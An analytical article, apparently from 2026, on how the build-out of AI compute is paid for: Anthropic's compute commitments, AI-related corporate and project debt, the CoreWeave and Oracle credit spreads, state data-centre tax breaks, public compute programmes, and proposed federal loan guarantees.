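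The need comes from the compute Anthropic has agreed to buy. Its five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. One contract, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

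Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments differ because the public filing redacts the figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two estimates. Reuters used an earlier confidential draft to count at least $518 billion over a decade, and reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including potential spending.

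If revenue keeps growing fast, Anthropic can pay these bills from sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. In the third, it grew by 47% while the compute bill grew by about 77%, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026). Each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter, and these growth rates imply about $1.70 in the third. Part of the decline may be temporary, because new capacity can arrive before the customers who will pay for it.

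Investors now have little direct power to slow Anthropic down. It has roughly $235 billion from the listing, the private sale and its existing cash, enough to pay for those five deals for more than two years without any revenue. Shareholders can't demand their money back, and the founders keep more than half the votes.

If money ran short later, research would be a larger target for cuts than serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to serve paying customers, and at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Serving customers brings in far more money than it costs, whereas training pays off only later.

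The developers' funding also affects the hyperscalers' cash flow. Amazon and Nvidia committed $80 billion to OpenAI in the round that closed in March, about two thirds of the total, and both sell computing products that AI developers need. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. When Anthropic pays Amazon, its investors' money becomes part of Amazon's operating cash flow. If investors stopped funding AI developers, the hyperscalers would bring in less cash when they needed more. Each percentage point of growth lost across the five companies would add about $5.4 billion to the gap.

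## What lenders will finance

A company with negative free cash flow needs outside money, and for AI compute much of that money is debt. By December 2, 2026, borrowers had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt that year, according to a Reuters analysis published by CNA. Hyperscalers raised $279 billion of it, more than 2.5 times their bond issuance in all of 2025. Five hyperscalers' combined share of new US investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) rose from 2% in 2024 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

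What lenders charge, and whether they lend at all, depends largely on who will repay them and what they can seize if nobody does.

### Who loses when a project fails

If Amazon sells company bonds to build a data centre that never gets customers, it still has to repay the bonds with money from its other businesses. Its shareholders bear the loss, and bondholders lose money only if the whole company can't pay. Amazon has issued about $99 billion of debt this year and Alphabet about $80 billion, including debt in foreign currencies (Brill 2026, *Who pays for the AI revolution?*).

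Project bonds put more of the risk on lenders. A developer sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to own a single project. That company borrows to build the project and repays the debt from the tenant's rent. If the building opens late or the tenant leaves, the lenders usually can't claim the developer's other assets. In late November S&P downgraded the bonds of one such borrower, Edged Compute, because delays in power transmission had pushed the opening of its Chicago data centre into 2028.

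Private credit means loans that investment funds and insurers make directly, without selling them on a public market. Meta arranged $27 billion this way in October 2025 for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, with Pimco and Blue Owl among the lenders, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). The funds' investors bear losses on such loans, and outsiders may notice those losses late because the loans seldom trade.

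Loans secured on chips are the most elaborate form of borrowing. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* describes how the neocloud CoreWeave uses them. CoreWeave signs a contract to supply Meta with computing capacity, and a separate entity borrows the money to buy the chips. The lenders take the chips and the contract as collateral, and Meta's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan.

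CoreWeave's lenders are paid first from each deal's cash, but they still depend on CoreWeave. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave* that, under the contracts the company has filed, customers have to pay only if it delivers. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from August lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. Repayment in the last two years therefore also depends on finding customers for ageing chips and on what they will pay.

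SpaceX leases its chips instead of buying them. A trust sells notes to investors and passes the money to another entity, which buys Nvidia chips and leases them to SpaceX. The rating agency KBRA expects the debt to stay off SpaceX's balance sheet, though SpaceX must report what it owes under the leases once they start (UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026)). If SpaceX stopped paying, the noteholders would have to recover their money from the chips and any claims under the leases.

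Lenders sometimes pass the risk of their loans to others. Patria.cz's *Hyperscaleři vydávají dluhopisy za biliony* reported in late 2025 that banks had provided most of the huge construction loans for data centres that Oracle will rent, and were looking for investors to take some of the risk. One method protects a bank against defaults on 5% to 15% of a pool of loans. Mutual funds, insurers and private equity firms have bought AI debt, so losses could reach many people who never chose to invest in data centres.

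### The selloff from October to December

Prices of AI debt began falling sharply in early October. SpaceX and Broadcom were considering new financings that might exceed $100 billion, and investors worried about how much more debt was coming. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk* attributed the fall to a saturated market more than to weaker borrowers. Then CoreWeave's bonds and shares crashed. Oracle had also sent a notice seeking to defer payments if a data centre in New Mexico was late, which drew attention to contract terms that let tenants delay or leave.

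Reuters measured how much credit spreads widened over the three months to early December, using 110 bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033. The table shows the results, with medians for groups.

| Borrower | Increase in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
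| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave leases | 290 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

On a new $10 billion bond, an increase of 15 basis points costs $15 million a year, which is trivial for Alphabet, while an increase of 557 basis points would cost $557 million a year. The selloff therefore put the most pressure on the companies with the least income from other businesses.

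The spreads understate the increase in borrowing costs because interest rates on US government debt also rose. Oracle sold notes due in 2029 at a yield of 4.6% in February and 7% in November, while its premium over Treasuries rose from 0.95 to 2.40 percentage points, according to Protos' *Nvidia's bad news is even worse for Oracle*. The premium accounts for 1.45 points of the 2.4-point rise, and higher Treasury yields for the other 0.95. AI borrowing may have contributed to those higher yields. In The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*, Mark Malek of Siebert Financial says investors might buy technology bonds instead of Treasuries, which would raise the government's borrowing costs.

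Yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds reached around 17.5%, which is roughly what the company would have had to offer to sell similar new bonds. The interest it pays on existing bonds is fixed, at 9.625% for those due in 2032. Yields rise when bond prices fall, because a new buyer gets the same payments for less money.

Investors were also nervous in the autumn of 2025, when the spread on a group of hyperscaler bonds rose from 50 to 78 basis points in about two months, but the hyperscalers went on to borrow far more in 2026. New debt also kept selling when investors grew nervous again. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of AI-related bonds between October 29 and November 6, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

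### How a higher price becomes a limit

Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays it in five equal annual payments. At an interest rate r, each payment in billions of dollars is:

10 × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

At 7% the payment is $2.44 billion a year, and at 17.5% it is $3.16 billion.

The cluster also has to cover its running costs. CoreWeave had 62% of its third-quarter revenue left before interest, tax and depreciation, by the adjusted measure in Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). A cluster with that margin would need $3.93 billion of revenue a year (2.44/0.62) to repay a loan at 7%, and about $1.50 billion of it would go on running costs. Those costs stay the same if the interest rate rises. In billions of dollars a year:

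| Interest rate | Loan payment | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.44 | 3.93 |
| 10% | 2.64 | 4.13 |
| 12.5% | 2.81 | 4.30 |
| 17.5% | 3.16 | 4.66 |

At 17.5% instead of 7%, the same chips must earn $0.72 billion more every year, or about 18% more revenue. The example leaves out profit for the owner and assumes the chips are worth nothing after five years.

A cluster that could earn $4.3 billion a year would cover its costs at any interest rate up to about 12.5%. At 17.5%, it would fall about $0.36 billion short each year, so the neocloud probably wouldn't build it unless it could raise its prices. CoreWeave raised prices in July and could do so again while computing capacity is scarce, but it couldn't easily charge more under a contract that already fixes the price. Higher interest rates therefore stop the least profitable projects first, and they have less effect when demand for AI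 is strong.

Lenders can restrain borrowers more by demanding faster repayment than by raising interest rates. The annual payment on $10 billion is $3.81 billion at 7% over three years, which is more than at 17.5% over five years. Brill reports that credit investors are increasingly asking for faster repayment, which interest rates alone would not show.

### When lenders refuse at any price

A higher interest rate makes a loan more profitable if the borrower repays it, but it also makes default more likely. Above some rate, a lender may prefer to refuse the loan. Economists call this credit rationing, and a borrower who faces it can't get the money by offering more interest.

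Credit ratings are one limit on what lenders will finance. S&P's lowest investment-grade rating is BBB−, and anything below that is junk. Many funds and insurers can hold only a limited amount of junk debt, so a one-notch downgrade to junk can shrink the pool of buyers for a company's debt even if its finances have barely changed. S&P cut Oracle to BBB− in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle one notch higher, though Moody's has a negative outlook.

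This threshold is less strict than it looks because rating agencies use judgement. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that S&P was too generous to Oracle. Investors also make their own assessments. Matthew Rees of L&G Asset Management said that Oracle's and SpaceX's debt was trading more like single-B debt, which is well below investment grade (UA.News, *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely*). Lenders charged Oracle more but didn't limit how much it could borrow. When it sold $10 billion of bonds in November, orders peaked at $38 billion (The Daily Upside, *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*).

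Lenders also limit how much they hold in one sector. For example, a hypothetical $100 billion fund that caps AI debt at 10% of its assets can hold at most $10 billion of it. Once the fund reaches that limit, it can't add more, even at a higher yield. If borrowers repay a fifth of that debt each year, the fund can make $2 billion of new loans annually, but its total AI lending can't grow unless the fund does.

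The best evidence that lenders are reaching their limits comes from Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, which draws on conversations with more than 30 bankers, money managers and other financiers. A lending executive at a large European bank said the bank was close to the most it could lend to the sector. Selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months, which delayed new lending. Some insurers that cover such loans had told the broker Willis Towers Watson months earlier that they were at or near their limits. Barclays wanted insurers to take more than half of the credit risk on over $10 billion of data-centre loans, which is more than many of them can absorb, according to Parkiet's *Bankom coraz trudniej przerzucać ryzyko finansowania AI*.

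Other lenders refuse projects without a dependable tenant. One hedge fund rejected a deal after finding that the customer could leave if the project was more than three months late. KKR avoids data centres in remote places because it might struggle to find another use for them when the leases end.

Lenders may also offer a smaller loan when the tenant is financially weak. Under an earlier loan, CoreWeave could borrow 90% of the cost for one class of customer, reportedly Microsoft, and 75% for another, reportedly OpenAI. CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion on capex in the third quarter. If it could borrow 90% of that, it would have to find about $1.5 billion elsewhere. If it could borrow only 75%, it would have to find about $3.6 billion, which is most of the $4.1 billion in cash it had at the end of September.

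Bloomberg's evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, and lenders benefit if borrowers believe that money is scarce. It also dates from around the end of October, before some of the year's largest deals closed. The evidence and those deals together suggest that lenders are limiting credit for particular kinds of project while still competing to finance others.

### How borrowers adapted

In November CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company would not use unsecured debt at current yields and didn't need to. It now plans instead to finance most of the remaining capex for its existing orders with secured loans, each tied to a customer contract, according to Toyo Keizai's *エヌビディアも出資するAIクラウドのコアウィーブが｢無担保社債に頼らない資金計画｣を提示 売上高は2.7倍に急成長*. These loans can cover 70% to 100% of the cost. Their interest rates have been 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points above a benchmark, near the bottom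 of that range for contracts with investment-grade customers and near the top for contracts with AI labs.

The next such loan drew more than $10 billion in orders. CoreWeave raised $4.35 billion in early December against its Meta contract, at 3 percentage points above the benchmark (UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*). Executives had expected the loan to yield 7% to 7.5%, while the company's unsecured bonds due in 2032 were yielding about 16.7%. At the bonds' yield, interest on $4.35 billion would be about $0.4 billion a year higher.

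CoreWeave largely avoided the 17.5% rate in the repayment example. Its debt cost an average of 7.9% at the end of September, 2.5 points less than a year before. On November 10, with some of its bonds yielding about 15%, the company raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range from $35 billion to $37 billion and said it could deliver capacity to customers sooner than planned. Customers were due to pay $9 billion in advance payments and deposits over the following three months, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts*.

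Secured lenders have first claim on the chips and the customers' payments, so the owners of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds depend on whatever remains. They may rationally demand 17% from a company that can borrow elsewhere at 7%. CoreWeave will have to repay or refinance those bonds when they mature in the early 2030s. It paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, about 23% of its revenue, and expects to pay around $1.1 billion in the fourth.

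More than 75% of the capex CoreWeave has committed to until 2027 is tied to investment-grade and enterprise customers, which should satisfy lenders as long as those customers keep signing contracts. OpenAI accounts for about a sixth of CoreWeave's order backlog. In early December *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would miss its internal fourth-quarter revenue target by nearly 20%, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading, according to the German article *CoreWeave Aktie*.

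SpaceX used its lease structure to borrow on a much larger scale. It had expected to raise about $40 billion, but investors wanted more than the original offer, so the arrangers increased the deal to about $44 billion. The anchor investors were BlackRock, Goldman's asset management arm and accounts advised by KKR (CNA, *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*). Three classes of the notes yielded between 7.66% and 8.36% (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*). KKR was avoiding some data centres at about the same time, so it was avoiding particular risks rather than AI debt in general.

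A borrower without a strong tenant can look for someone else to guarantee its payments. Broadcom has made a very large commitment to support Anthropic's leases of its chips and equipment, and a government guarantee could do the same with taxpayers' credit. But a guarantor takes on risk. Broadcom has the highest median spread of the five major chipmakers Reuters examined, at 123 basis points. Nvidia has also supported AI infrastructure companies financially. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, promised a more "disciplined" approach (Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s outlook cut to stable by Moody’s on governance concerns*). That approach may leave weaker neoclouds with fewer options.

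To reassure investors, Oracle promised on October 28 to sell no more than $20 billion of new shares and bonds through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing. It used the whole allowance on November 2. If Oracle keeps the promise, it will have to fund later growth from operating cash flow or from arrangements the promise doesn't cover, such as leases. But the limit is self-imposed, and Oracle could abandon it if investors would still lend.

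### Whether credit will set the pace

Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks credit may determine the pace of AI investment. He expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and, like S&P, expects a recovery by 2029. Invesco may own the debt of companies he discusses, and he says it is holding back money to invest as prices fall, so it would benefit if other lenders became more cautious.

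Several others share his concern. Diameter Capital Partners, a credit fund, wondered whether technology companies were too complacent in assuming they could borrow without limit. Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of the investment firm Oaktree, said widening spreads suggested that lenders either had as much of this debt as they wanted or were worried about the risks. Both firms buy debt and gain from terms that favor lenders, but their warnings still deserve some weight because they can decline deals.

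Banks that earn fees from arranging debt sales tend to see more room for borrowing. Goldman Sachs forecasts $440 billion of hyperscaler debt in 2027 and another $300 billion of borrowing for projects. Bank of America expects AI-related debt issuance to grow 31% to $685 billion in 2027. The brokerage Truist thinks investors have become too pessimistic about AI cloud companies, because higher prices and advance payments from customers will reduce the companies' need to borrow (CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts*).

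Even if these forecasts are right, lenders could still slow AI investment. If debt issuance grows 31% while the gap between capex and operating cash flow grows faster, companies will have to sell shares, use their reserves or build less. Lenders could also withdraw together, as they did from telecoms companies in the early 2000s, in which case the move to secured loans would offer much less protection.

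For now, the evidence suggests that lenders are constraining only some borrowers. They have made unsecured debt very expensive for CoreWeave and rejected some projects with weak contracts, while the four largest spenders can still borrow at nearly the same spreads as before. Bank of America expects issuance to fall 23% in 2028, to $531 billion. That could happen without lenders refusing to lend, because Brill expects the hyperscalers to need less borrowing from that year anyway.

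## Government money: tax breaks, state compute and guarantees

An AI developer that lenders turn down can ask the government for help. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could support borrowing for AI chips, and Trump administration officials ruled it out within two days. Governments already help pay for AI compute in other ways, mostly through tax breaks.

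### Federal expensing

The largest public contribution is probably a US corporate income tax rule called expensing. Under a July 2025 law, companies can deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment from their taxable profit in the first year. Without the rule, they would spread the deduction over about five years.

Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers and pays the 21% federal rate. Expensing cuts its tax by $2.1 billion in the first year. If it instead deducted the cost in equal parts over five years, it would save $0.42 billion in the first year and the other $1.68 billion over the next four. The total is the same either way, so expensing is in effect an interest-free government loan of $1.68 billion. At an interest rate of 7%, getting the money early is worth about $0.26 billion, or 2.6% of the servers' price.

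If the four biggest spenders put 65% of their roughly $725 billion of 2026 capex into equipment, and used all of it in the United States, expensing would defer about $79 billion of tax on that year's purchases. The actual figure is lower because some of the equipment is abroad. Companies report operating cash flow after tax, so part of the cash that pays for data centres is tax they will owe later. Once their purchases stop growing, their tax bills will rise because they will already have taken the deductions on older servers.

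Expensing helps the weakest borrowers least, because a neocloud without taxable profit cannot use the deduction until it becomes profitable.

### How the Texas exemption outgrew its budget

State governments give up far less revenue than the federal government, but their tax breaks have caused more political trouble. Madyson Fitzgerald reports in *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* that at least 37 states offer incentives that data centres can use. The most common is an exemption from sales tax, which in Texas saves a data centre 6.25% of the price of its equipment.

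Texas created its exemption in 2013, when lawmakers expected it to cover a small number of large projects. The figures below come from Cobler and Mahajan's *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (2026), Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*, and the newsletter Boondoggle.

| Period | State revenue given up |
|---|---|
| 2014–15, both years together | $14.6 million (forecast in 2013) |
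| 2014–22, each year | $5–30 million |
| 2023 | More than $150 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion (the forecast in February 2023 was $130 million) |
| 2026 | At least $1.3 billion |
| 2028–29, both years together | $3.3 billion (forecast in 2026) |

Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, also projects a cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Texas budgets for two years at a time, so the state's forecast is about $1.65 billion a year.

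The cost grew this fast because nobody had capped it. Boondoggle points out that no state with data-centre subsidies limits what one company can claim or what the state can lose in total. At Texas's 6.25% sales tax rate, a loss of $1.3 billion implies about $21 billion of untaxed purchases. Texas is also in the minority of states that exempt data centres' electricity from the tax, according to the lawyers Warner and Thornton (2026).

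The exemption therefore costs the state more as companies build more compute, much as fatigue rises with a country's arms in Richardson's model. But a state that is no longer willing to bear that cost can withdraw only the subsidy, which is a small part of the compute's price.

In Texas, opposition began with the state's budget writers. Joan Huffman, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, called the new numbers "unsustainable" and said she might file a bill to repeal the exemption. At her committee's hearing in July 2026, officials testified that they had audited only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres. Six of the 20 had broken the terms, and at least four of those had not created the required jobs (The Texas Tribune (2026)). They will have to repay the tax.

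Opponents could then compare the tax exemption with things voters wanted. Cobler and Mahajan report that the revenue the state gives up in a year would pay for its new school voucher programme. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools and giving billions to data centres. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in November, campaigned to end the exemption, though that decision belongs to the state legislature, which meets in January. Warner and Thornton expect exemptions, including those for existing projects, to be a major target in that session.

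Texas lawmakers have let a tax break lapse before. Chapter 313 excused manufacturers from local school property taxes, and it expired after its cost passed $1 billion a year.

Campaigners also argue that much of the money goes to data centres that would have been built anyway. Every Texan, which wants the exemption repealed, cites a 2025 Georgia study in its *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers*. The study found that 70% of data-centre projects in Georgia did not need subsidies. The proportion in Texas could be quite different, but if only 30% of the equipment there came because of the exemption, the state would give up about 21 cents for every dollar of equipment it attracted (0.0625/0.3).

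### The states that cut their tax breaks

Several states have already narrowed their tax breaks or voted to end them. TechRadar's *'A self-inflicted hit'* and The Spokesman-Review's *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1* describe the changes in the Pacific Northwest. *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) covers Pennsylvania, and *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) covers Virginia.

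| State | Change in 2026 | What companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Existing data centres pay 6.5% sales tax on replacement equipment | Exemption for new sites |
| Oregon | One-year halt to data-centre tax breaks, passed in March | The breaks can return afterwards |
| Pennsylvania | Legislature passed a repeal in late June | |
| Virginia | New tax on data centres' electricity use | Sales-tax exemption |

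Virginia shows how hard a full repeal can be. Its sales tax exemption for data centres costs about $1.6 billion a year, compared with a forecast of up to $1.54 million when lawmakers created it in 2008. The state Senate voted for the exemption to end in January 2027, but the House kept it (Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*). Data centres reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases and 1,610 net new jobs for fiscal 2025. At Virginia's 5.3% rate, that is about $1.1 million of lost tax per new job. The jobs figure may miss much of the construction work, however, and local governments also gain tax revenue.

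Washington's change may raise more money than it first appears to. A building that lasts 25 years needs new servers about every six years, so most of the equipment installed in it will be replacements. The change also gives companies a reason to build new sites instead of refurbishing old ones, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

States worry that companies will leave if they end a tax break and other states don't. Washington state senator Chris Gildon opposed his state's bill in February, warning that it would put Washington at a disadvantage to Oregon. Oregon halted its tax breaks the next month. Companies would have fewer places to go if enough states acted together, but similar proposals have struggled in Arizona, Georgia and Maryland.

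Even a general repeal would probably slow construction only a little. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeal could raise project costs by 7% or more. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loan repaid over five years, adding Texas's 6.25% sales tax to the price would raise the annual payment about as much as raising the interest rate from 7% to 9.3%. That could stop a project with thin margins, but the largest companies could absorb it. According to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, some are already promising to take fewer taxpayer subsidies, which suggests that they can manage without them.

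The national total is also small. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) cites a Good Jobs First count that ten states gave up about $3.1 billion a year. That is less than 1% of what the four biggest spenders invested in 2025. The count is incomplete because at least 14 states do not disclose their losses (Fortune, 2026), and the Texas and Virginia figures have since grown. But even a total several times larger would be a small share of capex.

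### Publicly funded compute

Governments also buy compute directly, mainly for researchers, start-ups and public services. The table compares some of the main programmes with the four companies' 2026 capex, about $2 billion a day. Dollar amounts use exchange rates from around the time of each announcement.

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Days of private capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" | February 2025 | €20 billion ($21 billion) | 10 |
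| UK supercomputer in Edinburgh | June 2025 | Up to £750 million ($1 billion) | 0.5 |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | March 2024 | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) | 0.6 |
| Japanese support for chips and AI, to fiscal 2030 | November 2024 | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | 33 |
| US National AI Research Resource, six years | Proposed January 2023 | $2.6 billion | 1.3 |

Several of these totals overstate what governments will spend on compute. The European Commission wants private partners to share the cost of its gigafactories, the Indian programme also pays for training and start-ups, and much of the Japanese money is for making chips. The American figure is a task force's proposal, and the National Science Foundation began with a much smaller pilot in 2024.

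In Britain, a budget limit stopped public compute projects. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, because its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. Ministers revived the Edinburgh project ten months later with up to £750 million. The cut mattered to British researchers, but it was less than the four companies now spend on capex in a day.

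Gulf sovereign funds, which invest their states' wealth, have more money and fewer political constraints. They don't depend on voters approving an annual budget, but oil income and expected returns still limit them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. In October 2025 it joined a group that agreed to buy the operator Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Buying an existing operator adds no compute unless the new owners expand it.

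The US government has also begun to buy shares in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion, including $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Buying shares in a chipmaker helps its finances but does not pay for data centres' chips. A policy analyst told CBS News that the administration had bought its stakes without congressional approval (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

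Federal loans also support the power supply. *Trump Gives $17.5 Billion in Loans for 10 Nuclear Reactors* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that the money will speed up reactors to meet data-centre demand. The reactors are due to start running in the mid-2030s, so they cannot relieve a power shortage before then.

### Who asked for a guarantee

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower does not. OpenAI began asking for federal help in March 2025, when it wrote to the White House in favour of tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked officials to extend a semiconductor tax credit to more of the AI supply chain, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

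In early November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further at a *Wall Street Journal* conference. She said a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against the same equity. Asked whether she meant a federal guarantee, she replied "Exactly" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that using the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories and had not formally applied (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*).

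David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any that failed, as Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials said the idea was not under consideration.

### Why a guarantee costs so little on paper

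Friar was right that a federal guarantee could lower borrowing costs. It could cut a neocloud's interest rate from the 17.5% in the earlier repayment example to 7% or less, because lenders would be relying on the Treasury for repayment.

It would also let a company build more with the same equity. If lenders finance 75% of a project, $10 billion of equity supports $40 billion of construction. If a guarantee persuades them to finance 90%, the same equity supports $100 billion:

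10/(1 − 0.75) = 40

10/(1 − 0.90) = 100

The federal budget would show very little of this. Under a 1990 law, the government records the expected lifetime cost of a guarantee when it backs the loan, not the amount it has promised to cover. Suppose it guarantees $100 billion of AI debt and expects borrowers to default on 5% of it. If it expects to recover 60% of the defaulted loans by selling chips and buildings, the cost, before any fees and ignoring the timing of payments, is:

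$100 billion × 0.05 × 0.4 = $2 billion

Congress would have to provide only $2 billion to support $100 billion of borrowing. A 2% fee would reduce the recorded cost to zero.

But AI borrowers are likely to fail together, and chips would fetch less if many were sold at once. If borrowers defaulted on 40% of the debt and the government recovered only 30% of that, it would lose $28 billion. The Treasury would cover the extra loss without a new vote in Congress. Budget rules therefore do little to restrain a guarantee at the start, when Congress could still refuse it.

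The main obstacle is political. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution against rescuing AI companies or their lenders (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). The conservative writer Daniel Horowitz also opposes a rescue (Horowitz, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down the danger in late October, arguing that the neoclouds paying high interest rates were a small part of the industry (Bnews, *Bộ trưởng Tài chính Mỹ trấn an lo ngại*).

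Governments can also help borrowers without promising them money. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation. They classify as covert a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and the House has not yet approved. They acknowledge that the bill contains no explicit promise to rescue AI companies. They also report that the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled this summer that some data-centre debt would be exempt from key rules, which makes the debt easier to sell.

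"Bailout" seems too strong a word for a permitting bill that would help healthy companies as well as failing ones. But this kind of help costs the government little or nothing, so a fiscal limit doesn't stop it.

OpenAI found a private guarantor in Nvidia, which announced a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus in August 2026. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. Nvidia has since said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way (Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026)). Horowitz estimates that Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under all its guarantees, which is less than its profit over two recent quarters.

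However, Nvidia's profit depends on the same boom. If AI companies began to default, Nvidia would probably lose sales just as lenders demanded payment on its guarantees. The federal government collects taxes from the whole economy, so its guarantee would be most valuable when Nvidia was least able to pay.

### What a determined government could pay

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual examples of an all-out national effort. Each cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, according to Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) puts NASA's total spending at about 0.8% of GDP at the height of Apollo.

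AI capex is already much larger. The 2025 and 2027–29 figures below come from Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026). The 2026 figure is the four companies' $725 billion divided by the size of the US economy, which Waters puts at roughly $31 trillion in *It's Already Happening*.

| | Share of US GDP in one year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak | 0.4% |
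| All of NASA, peak | about 0.8% |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Four biggest spenders' capex, 2026 | about 2.3% |
| Hyperscaler capex, expected each year in 2027–29 | about 3% |

The companies spend some of this money abroad and on things other than AI, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion. An effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak would cost about $124 billion a year today, enough to cover about two months of the four companies' capex.

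The US government could pay for more than that if it chose to. As a share of GDP, the typical defence boom in the IMF's research raised annual military spending by more than the four companies' entire 2026 capex. Most governments behind these booms were responding to a military threat. This suggests that a government that felt threatened could find the money, but it is little evidence of what a government would do if its voters were mainly worried about their electricity bills.

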